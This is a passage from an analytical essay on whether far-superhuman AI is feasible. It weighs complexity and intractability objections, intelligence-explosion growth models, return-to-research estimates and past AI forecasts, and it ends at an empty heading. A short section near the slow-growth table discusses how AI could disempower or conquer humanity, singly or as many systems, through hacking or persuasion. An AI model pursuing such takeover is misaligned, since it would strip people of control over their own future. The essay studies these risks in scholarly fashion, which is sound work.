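The definition also leaves open how far a method can be extended. A method that people can easily improve may take them from an average human to a slightly cleverer one and then stop producing gains. Learning from human examples might work like this, with the machine's ability levelling off near that of the people it learns from. Go offers some evidence against this. DeepMind's first champion program trained on human games, and later versions became superhuman purely by playing themselves. But the rules of Go settle who won, and a machine that practises diplomacy against itself has no such rules to judge the result.

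Chalmers considers whether human intelligence is a local peak, where any small change to a mind makes it worse. He thinks this is unlikely because minds can vary in so many ways that some path upwards probably exists, and because designers can jump to a very different design even when no gradual path leads there. He then argues that AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans) would lead to AI++ (AI far more intelligent than humans) through machines designing better machines. This step is a claim about self-improvement and needs separate assumptions.

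### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI software company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, maintain that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Simplified from a reconstruction by the computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, their argument runs:

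1. A computer can do only what a mathematical model tells it to do.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can model a complex system well enough for that.
5. So human-level AI is impossible, and so is anything beyond it.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system's parts and boundaries keep changing, outside energy keeps the system away from equilibrium, and tiny differences can grow into large ones. Weather and stock markets are examples. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a computer model of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures the weather only in part.

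Landgrebe and Smith's most formal point in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a bet that multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. If many gamblers each start with $100, their average after one round is $105. But a gambler who wins once and loses once has $90, and nearly everyone who keeps playing eventually loses almost all their money, so the group's average is a poor guide to what will happen to any one gambler.

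They apply this to machine learning. A system that learns from examples should do well on new cases if those come from the same distribution as its training data. They argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the future always differs from the data, and good results in training don't guarantee good results on new cases.

One traditional reply relies on the theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that this theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. Another reply relies on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain this way would require knowing the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles. They add that even then the simulation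 would follow only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment.

That last objection also applies to a living person, who follows one course of events and cannot predict an open environment, but is intelligent anyway. The particle count is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain atom by atom, but Chalmers's emulation needs only approximate patterns of behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith also say that they are materialists, and that they don't claim a complex system is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. Their case is therefore about what people can find out and build, and does not bear on whether human-level AI is physically possible.

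Landgrebe and Smith's argument has several gaps as a case against building far-superhuman AI. Showing that success isn't guaranteed doesn't show that it's impossible. Rapaport points out that they consider only known kinds of mathematical model and don't prove that nobody will invent others. He also asks why a model has to be so accurate. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that crashes less often than people do would be good enough.

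Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, turns this into a dilemma. If people really do cope with hurricanes and market crashes, they do so with rough and often mistaken models, so rough models are enough. If they don't, then coping with such things isn't necessary for human-level intelligence. Either way, a machine doesn't need the kind of model that Landgrebe and Smith say is unobtainable.

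Simon also distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another thing of the same kind. Meteorologists can't say to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build a model that behaves like hurricanes in general. Similarly, an engineer who can't duplicate your mind might still build a mind. This seems right to me, though it doesn't show that the engineer will succeed.

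The least supported step is the claim that builders need a model of the brain. Evolution produced brains without a model, and farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Landgrebe and Smith's one testable prediction is that machines will fail on sequences "absent from their training material". A fair test is whether a system can solve problems that nobody had solved when it was trained.

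### An intractability proof

While Landgrebe and Smith argue from the nature of complex systems, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a theorem. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to create human-like AI by machine learning, and they make the job as easy as they can:

- Human cognition is a form of computation, so an algorithm for it exists.
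- Ingenia can sample pairs of situations and human behaviours, without errors or bias.
- Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- The finished algorithm must fit within a fixed length.
- It only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

Suppose there are 100 possible responses to a situation and people might give any of five. Random guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and Ingenia's algorithm has to beat that. In symbols, for an algorithm A, a situation s, the set B of all behaviours and the set B_s of human-like ones, the requirement is

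Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where n measures how complicated the situations are, and the margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. Ingenia's method also needs a reasonable chance of finding such an algorithm.

The proof relies on a puzzle. You are given some data and must say whether a short program predicts it perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, knowing that one of the two is true. If Ingenia had a method that always worked, you could solve the puzzle quickly by running the method on the data and checking whether the result beat chance. But the puzzle is NP-hard, and almost all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution. So Ingenia has no such method. Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that no learning method, present or future, could make the task practical, and that AI resembling a human mind,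 though possible in principle, is therefore astronomically unlikely within the next few decades.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the flaw. The proof requires a method that works on the puzzle's data, which can follow almost any pattern that a fast program can generate, whereas Ingenia needs one that works on human behaviour. That behaviour is highly structured, since people mostly write grammatical sentences and make legal chess moves. Similarly, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard in general but easy if all the cities lie along one road.

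Guerzhoy shows that the argument would also rule out things machines can already do. If it is made about the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, rather than about human behaviour, the same reasoning implies that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, which machines learned to do years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Repairing the proof would be difficult because it would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically and showing that even learning systems with built-in tendencies suited to that behaviour cannot learn it. Showing this for an especially hard part of human behaviour would not help unless that part matters. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that people encrypt with a secret random key, but a good AI scientist would not need to. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human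 behaviour is learnable, so the question remains open.

Even if the theorem were repaired, it would not refute the feasibility premise, because it concerns AI that behaves like people. A system can outperform people without behaving like them, as chess programs do.

### One scale, or none

Some critics think "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning, because intelligence includes memory, planning, creativity and many other abilities, and no formula combines them into one number. If they are right, the idea of a series of ever more intelligent machines may not make sense.

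This objection damages some formulations of the argument. Chalmers defines AI++ as exceeding the cleverest human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse, which assumes that the two gaps can be measured. He concedes that his argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. But the feasibility premise doesn't depend on a scale. There is no agreed measure of athletic ability, yet an adult beats a toddler at every event. Similarly, a machine that outperforms people at science, strategy, engineering and the other tasks that matter is superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

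The remaining question, whether these abilities go together, is empirical. Chalmers restates his argument with two separate capacities, one that helps to build better machines (such as programming) and one that people care about (such as scientific reasoning). Progress in the first matters only if it brings progress in the second. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but machines may not follow the same pattern. For example, a machine could become a superb programmer and remain a poor judge of people. Chalmers calls the extent of the correlation an open question.

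### Universal reasoners

Another objection is that humans can do any reasoning that a superior mind could. With enough paper and patience, a person can carry out any procedure that a computer can. Deutsch has similarly argued that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. The online list *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes a related view, that human intelligence "already covers most of what intelligence can do".

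Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, given how little working memory they have. Even if they can do so with paper, universality concerns what a reasoner could eventually finish, not how quickly. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need more than 300 years to do a billion of them, while an ordinary processor needs about a second. A home computer from 1985 was universal in the same sense as a modern data centre, but far less powerful. Such differences matter in a war or a race to patent a drug, where an answer can come too late to be useful.

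The objection weakens the case for quality superintelligence, but not the case for speed or collective superintelligence. If people can understand any explanation given enough time, then the gap between a superintelligence and us would not be like the gap between us and mice, because no amount of time would teach a mouse chemistry.

A separate claim is that humans already perform close to the limit of what is possible. Whether this is true depends on the task. Nobody can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because a player who makes no mistakes can always force at least a draw. In chess, however, programs now play far better than the world champion. Forecasting and persuasion may leave less room to improve on human performance, but that matters more for the premise that AI could take over than for the premise that far-superhuman AI can be built.

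### The technical plateau

The idea of a technical plateau, in which the science proves too hard for AI to become extremely powerful, has had serious support. The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* cites a 2022 poll of 97 AI researchers in which 22% said that artificial general intelligence would never happen.

Cappelen and colleagues raise three challenges to this story: AI near human level could improve itself, millions of human-level AIs might be dangerous enough without superintelligence, and scaling laws suggest that human-level AI is on its way. The first two apply only once AI gets close to human level and don't address a plateau well below it, so the case against the story depends mostly on the third.

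Defenders of a plateau reply that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on and machine-written text is a poor substitute. Cappelen and colleagues answer that these difficulties matter for the next few decades, but their question covers a few thousand years. A plateau would last that long only if there were an obstacle that no future method could overcome. Van Rooij and her colleagues claim to have proved that every method of machine learning faces such an obstacle, but their proof does not cover human behaviour in particular. Landgrebe and Smith also claim to have found an obstacle, but they have not shown that people need the models they say cannot be built.

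Human brains exist, so a permanent physical barrier below human level is very unlikely. A permanent barrier at exactly human level would be a strange coincidence. People might still fail for practical reasons, because they don't find the right design or can't afford to build it. A stall of fifty years would be consistent with every argument for feasibility.

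## Whether AI would improve itself quickly

Chalmers's last step, from AI more intelligent than any human to AI far more intelligent than any human, relies on machines designing better machines. Good had made the same argument in 1965:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
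4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

An intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. Good's first three steps lead to a better machine but not to an explosion. Suppose the machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Each machine is better than the last, but none is more than 22% better than the original. Good needed a further assumption about how quickly improvements get harder as the machines making them get smarter.

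### Bostrom's formula and a growth model

Bostrom expresses the missing assumption as a formula:

Rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that people and machines put into improving an AI. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. Once an AI does most of its own design work, optimisation power rises with its intelligence, and how quickly the AI improves depends on how recalcitrance changes.

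A simple model makes this precise. Let I be the AI's intelligence, and suppose that

dI/dt = c·I^r

where c sets the starting pace and r describes how strongly extra intelligence speeds up further improvement. If optimisation power is proportional to intelligence, then r equals 1 when recalcitrance stays constant, is below 1 when it rises, and is above 1 when it falls.

- If r is below 1, intelligence keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate declines.
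- If r is exactly 1, the percentage growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential.
- If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and the equation reaches infinity on a finite date.

The table starts with I = 1 and c = 0.1 a year, so intelligence initially grows by 10% a year in all three cases.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
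| 40 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 50 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

When r isn't 1, the solution is I = [1 + (1 − r)ct]^(1/(1 − r)). With r = 0.8, this gives 2⁵ = 32 after 50 years. With r = 1.2, the bracket shrinks to zero after 50 years, and raising it to the power −5 makes the result infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) takes the infinite value as a sign that the equation will stop fitting before that date. After ten years (the first row of the table), the three cases are hard to tell apart, so rough early measurements may not show which one we are in.

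Growth is much faster in Bostrom's own illustration. He assumes that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, which makes r equal to 2 once the AI's own effort dominates. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He thought it highly likely that the rise to superintelligence would take between minutes and a few years.

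### Thorstad's five objections

The most detailed philosophical criticism is Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, and disputes only how quickly AI would improve after that.

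**Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.** Few things grow at an accelerating rate for long. World population growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, and a famous model published in 1960 implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. It is now late 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion. Thorstad is right that a defender needs reasons to expect fast growth to continue, beyond the fact that it has started. But an AI that grew explosively for only a year or two and then levelled off might already be far beyond us.

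**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the careless fish get caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry made up for an eighteen-fold drop in research productivity with far more labour and capital. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the problems themselves have become harder.

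This evidence establishes diminishing returns, but an explosion can happen despite them. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies chip capacity by about three million. Over the same period, the research effort needed to keep up that pace rose eighteen-fold, so capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. If twice the capacity could run twice as many automated researchers, the supply of researchers would have grown far faster than the research effort needed. Chips couldn't do research in 1971, and the industry also needed factories, but the example shows that "ideas get harder to find" doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1.

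**A single bottleneck can limit the whole speed-up.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Building chip factories and generating electricity are plausible examples of the slow tenth. This is a good argument against growth without limit, but as Ord points out, a tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade of progress every year without any explosion.

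**Physical limits will slow the growth of hardware.** The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly produces more heat than engineers can easily remove. These limits would do less to prevent rapid self-improvement driven by software, in which better algorithms get more out of the chips that companies already own. Software must have a limit too, but nobody knows how close it is.

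**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power led to only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

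Ord responds to the evidence from games. Chess and Go ratings use the logarithmic Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. Steady gains in rating are therefore also exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither description is the correct one, so the ratings can't show that intelligence grows slowly. Ord also shows that a quantity that reaches infinity on a given date does so on a logarithmic scale as well, so the choice of scale can change how fast growth looks but not whether it reaches infinity by a given date.

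His reply doesn't overturn Thorstad's point that more transistors don't make a proportionally better thinker. But more transistors can run more copies of the same thinker, and the question is then how much research the extra copies can get done.

### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers defends a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person, helped to create the computer, whereas the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his case can't show that large returns will continue through many rounds of improvement. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design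 ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Both objections succeed, and even without them, one example couldn't support a claim about what always happens.

Bostrom offers five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three of them are that engineers could quickly improve the first brain emulation, that an AI could absorb the contents of a vast library, and that it could move to better hardware. Thorstad thinks these could plausibly produce quick early gains but sees no reason to think the gains would continue. The other two are that a single software insight might produce superintelligence and that an AI might become good enough at general reasoning to start improving itself. Thorstad says these two only restate the hypothesis.

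Thorstad also challenges the evidence behind Bostrom's most explosive model. Bostrom assumes that capacity has doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance falls as capacity grows, but the effort actually rose eighteen-fold. If doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress, and doubling chip capacity doubles an AI's design effort, correcting this mistake lowers r only from 2 to about 1.8. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends mainly on his other claim, that intelligence grows much less than proportionally with hardware.

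He shows that neither philosopher had made a strong case for an explosion. This doesn't show that an explosion is improbable unless one agrees with him that it was very improbable to begin with. *Against the singularity hypothesis* also targets extreme growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to this kind of criticism, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It defends a moderate version, in which self-improvement changes AI capabilities enough to matter for safety within a short time. In Lakatos's terms, this revises the protective belt by dropping the claim of extreme speed while keeping self-improvement as the mechanism. The moderate version is easier to believe but rules out less, so no one can test it without numbers for how much capabilities would change and how quickly.

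### Measuring the return to research

Economists have started to supply those numbers. They usually estimate the *return to research*, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research and that software twice as good supplies twice as much research labour. If the return is above one, doubling cumulative effort more than doubles the research labour available, so progress accelerates. If it is below one, progress slows.

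The underlying equation is

dA/dt = A^(1 − β)·E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes the simple growth model with r = 1 + λ − β. The return to research, λ/β, is a different number from r, but both are above one exactly when λ is greater than β.

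*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Eth and Davidson. The ranges given for these estimates are not all of the same statistical type.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
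| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above one, but most of the ranges include values below one. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in a field. If they defined the field too narrowly or too broadly, the estimate could be wrong in either direction.

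In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how much such returns would speed up progress. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI does all the research, and nothing else slows it down, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

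The λ of 1.40 looks odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, even though Chan and colleagues expect researchers to duplicate one another's work. If we lower λ to 1 and keep the same return to research, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years. The conclusion still holds, but a return to research slightly below one would reverse it.

They also give reasons why the true return might be lower or higher. Computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover, so some gains credited to better software may have come from bigger computers. If so, the return would be lower with a fixed stock of computers. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including these would raise the estimated return.

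### Better researchers, or just more of them

The computers needed to run a large automated workforce already exist. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. If a day of expert research takes about 500,000 tokens, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the 500,000 figure is off by a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes that AI as good as the best human researchers would cost no more to run than current AI.

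Twenty million researchers may be less useful than they sound. Tadepalli objects that standard growth models let quantity replace quality, so that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model avoids this by treating research as a collection of tasks and separating two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much work an AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform. *Capability* is the share of research tasks it can perform.

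An intelligence explosion requires AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to people still hold up progress. Improving capability alone lets AI do more kinds of tasks, but the same computers have to cover them all, so the automated workforce never grows.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency mainly from the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Pooling this with three other estimates gives efficiency growth of about 2.5 times a year, while research staff at leading laboratories grew by about 2.4 times a year. The return on efficiency is therefore barely above one. For capability, Tadepalli uses the lengthening of the tasks that AI can complete, and gets a return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. In a simulation that drew all the inputs at random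 from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws produced an explosion, though Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of one. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest progress in efficiency and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

This model seems to be the best available guide to what people disagree about. A sceptic and a believer could both accept it and differ only over whether efficiency grows somewhat faster or slower than the research effort behind it. But the model leaves out researchers' need for computing power for training and experiments, which may be the more serious obstacle.

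### Compute, data and time

Researchers test new ideas by training AI systems, which takes computing power, or "compute". If testing an idea properly requires a very large experiment, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily a firm can replace compute with researchers and still make the same progress.

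Their two models gave opposite answers. In the main model, researchers could largely replace compute, so an explosion could happen with a fixed stock of computers. The other model accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, and in it more labour was useless without more compute, and vice versa. The data on research compute and wages were also limited. Which model is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, and Chan and colleagues conclude that nobody has the data to say.

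Training data could also run short. Text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace past 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI can generate its own practice material, because a computer can check the answers. Much of AI research is similar, since an AI can make a change and measure the result. This works less well in most of biology, where experiments have to wait for cells to grow.

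Each round of self-improvement also takes time. Large training runs can last three months or more. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time" and proves that if it can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite on a finite date, however much each round improves it. He finds it quite plausible that each round would improve capability by a fixed percentage. If so, growth might accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, become a very fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and eventually level off. That would rule out the curve in Bostrom's model, but people living through it could still see it as an explosion.

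### What the laboratories report

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment. The following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

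The two statements are less contradictory than they look, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress without making progress accelerate, especially if problems are getting harder at the same time. The News International also describes self-improvement broadly enough to include AI that helps scientists debug code. By that definition, self-improvement is happening. The share of code changes in which AI did at least about three-quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, though people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of changes.

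Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing something newer, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can divide the same progress into more products. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also planned to spend about $205 billion on infrastructure that year, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI research from that of more computers. The October report is stronger evidence about acceleration because it rests on a measured trend.

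Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But they judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough for an explosion. So far, AI has automated much of the work without clearly producing results faster. Bottlenecks would produce that pattern, but so would the early stage of an explosion, before AI can do the remaining tasks.

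### If growth is slow

If r is only 0.8, intelligence in the example with c = 0.1 still reaches a thousand times its starting level, but it takes about 149 years, compared with 69 years when r = 1 and 37 when r = 1.2. Slow growth delays far-superhuman AI without ruling it out, so most versions of the two capability premises don't require an intelligence explosion.

| Version | Does it need an explosion? |
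|---|---|
| Feasible in principle | No. What physics allows doesn't depend on how fast people get there. |
| Feasible in practice | No. Decades of ordinary research could be enough. |
| Feasible soon after human-level AI | Usually. Without one, something else, such as a huge increase in compute, has to cause the rapid rise. |
| Loss of control by any route | No. People could hand over power gradually. |
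| Conquest by many AIs | No. The AIs could grow in number and influence over decades. |
| Conquest by one AI | Not strictly, but an explosion is the main reason to expect one AI to get far ahead of its rivals. |

Thorstad accepts that some arguments for AI risk, including Carlsmith's, don't rely on an intelligence explosion, and he approves of the change. But he thinks it gives their defenders more to prove. If AI improves slowly, rivals have time to catch up and people have time to respond, so it is harder to see how one system would dominate. Defenders also have to explain how less extraordinary abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, could permanently disempower humanity, when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. And if the danger is far off, safety research done today may not apply to the systems that eventually cause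 it.

The point about rivals counts mainly against conquest by one AI. Extra time helps much less against gradual disempowerment, which happens because people keep choosing to rely on AI. The point about abilities applies to every kind of conquest. Even if an intelligence explosion produced a far more capable AI sooner, defenders of the argument would still have to show that such an AI could defeat people who control the weapons and the power supply.

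## What progress in language models shows about feasibility

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the case for the feasibility premise rested almost entirely on arguments about brains, evolution and physics. Language models have since added a different kind of evidence. A language model is a neural network, a program loosely inspired by the brain, trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. People now use these models to write software and prove theorems, and the best ones do both at a level few experts expected so early.

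Hardly any defenders of the premise had said that this progress would come from predicting text, yet defenders often treat it as confirmation. Lakatos gave little credit to a theory whose supporters explain a success only after it has happened.

### Why prediction might matter

The philosopher John Worrall thought that evidence can support a theory if nobody used it to build the theory, however long people have known about it. Philosophers call such evidence use-novel. Mercury's orbit is the standard example. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. In 1915 Einstein derived this figure from his new theory, which had no quantity he could adjust to fit it, so the old anomaly strongly supported the theory.

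A Newtonian could suppose that unseen matter near the Sun is pulling on Mercury, and pick whatever amount gives 43 arcseconds. She could then use the orbit to calculate how much matter there is if Newton was right, but this would give her no reason to think that he was. Worrall allows accommodation only the limited role of helping people who already accept a theory's core choose between versions of it.

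Neither Good's argument of 1965 nor Bostrom's of 2014 was based on language models, so progress in these models is use-novel for both. But evidence supports a theory only if the theory makes the evidence more likely, and neither argument implied that training a program to predict text would lead to capable AI.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), give a different reason to care about prediction. A curve with enough bends can pass through any ten points, measurement errors included, and then miss the eleventh badly, which is called overfitting. Suppose Penny draws her curve through ten points and correctly predicts the eleventh, while Annie draws hers after seeing all eleven. Penny's success is a sign that she didn't overfit, and we have no such sign for Annie.

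If we can see how Annie chose her curve, though, Penny may lose her advantage. Annie might have used a rule that penalises bends, such as Akaike's, which prefers the curve with the highest value of

ln L − k

where L is the probability that the curve gives to the data and k is the number of quantities she could adjust. Her curve might then be the better one, since she had more data. On this account prediction has no special power of its own. It matters most when nobody can check how many versions of a theory its supporters tried, which is usually the case for theories that people state in words.

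The same worry applies to forecasters. If hundreds of people guess when human-level AI will arrive, some will look accurate by luck, and singling them out afterwards is also a kind of overfitting. To avoid this, the record of forecasts has to include the wrong ones.

### What people forecast before 2020

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom made a case for expecting superintelligence by about 2033. He estimated that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, expected computers to reach that range fairly soon, and thought researchers might get the software by imitating how brains learn. He later added that he put the probability of superintelligence by that date below 50%. He was more cautious in *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses several routes, including brain emulation and genetic selection, without committing to neural networks. The book reports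 a survey in which experts gave human-level machines an even chance of arriving by about 2040, and Bostrom thought they had assigned too little probability to much later dates.

Two smaller predictions in the book are easier to check. He wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade, and DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, two years after the book came out. He also thought that a machine that understood language as well as an adult could probably do everything else a human mind can do, or nearly everything. This prediction has held up less well, because language models now handle text about as well as most adults but still do some ordinary work poorly.

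The roboticist Hans Moravec was closer to right about what drives progress. In 1998 he argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers' hardware does, and that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. He estimated that this would take 100 trillion instructions a second, roughly what a good gaming graphics card can do today.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, published the best-known forecast. At the end of 2011 he gave a probability distribution for human-level AI with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025, and noted that he hadn't changed his earlier estimate. He relied on the growth of computing power and data, and expected machines to learn most of their abilities. He also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, language and movement within eight years. This took longer than he predicted. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat,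 caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm, appeared in 2022. His mean date of 2028 hasn't arrived yet, but it looks much more plausible now than it did to his colleagues at the time. When Katja Grace and others surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by about 2061. The researchers also expected AI to take until about 2050 to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, but AI systems did so by the end of 2025.

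Yudkowsky was less accurate about how AI would be developed. In 2008 blog posts, he criticised researchers who hoped to get intelligence out of neural networks without understanding how intelligence works. He expected a small team with the right insights to matter more than enormous amounts of data and hardware. In a 2023 interview, he said GPT-4 was somewhat smarter than he had thought the technology would get.

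Yudkowsky did better in a public disagreement with Paul Christiano. In 2022 Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky's view by about two to one, which is modest support. The disagreement was about how fast AI would progress, and Christiano never doubted that such AI was possible.

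The most exact forecasts came from people who measured scaling. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the error and C is the compute, and the formula holds only if other resources grow along with compute. Ten times as much compute cuts the error by about 11%. Later that year, GPT-3's error followed the same curve over another hundredfold increase in compute, with only small deviations. OpenAI then forecast GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

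These predictions could easily have failed, since nobody had a theory that required the curve to continue. They support the claim that bigger networks predict text better, but researchers needed further measurements to find out what else a network will be able to do when its error falls by another 11%.

"Superintelligence is possible" contained no such forecast. If language models had stalled in 2020, its defenders could reasonably have said that engineers would succeed later by another method.

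### Limits that sceptics predicted

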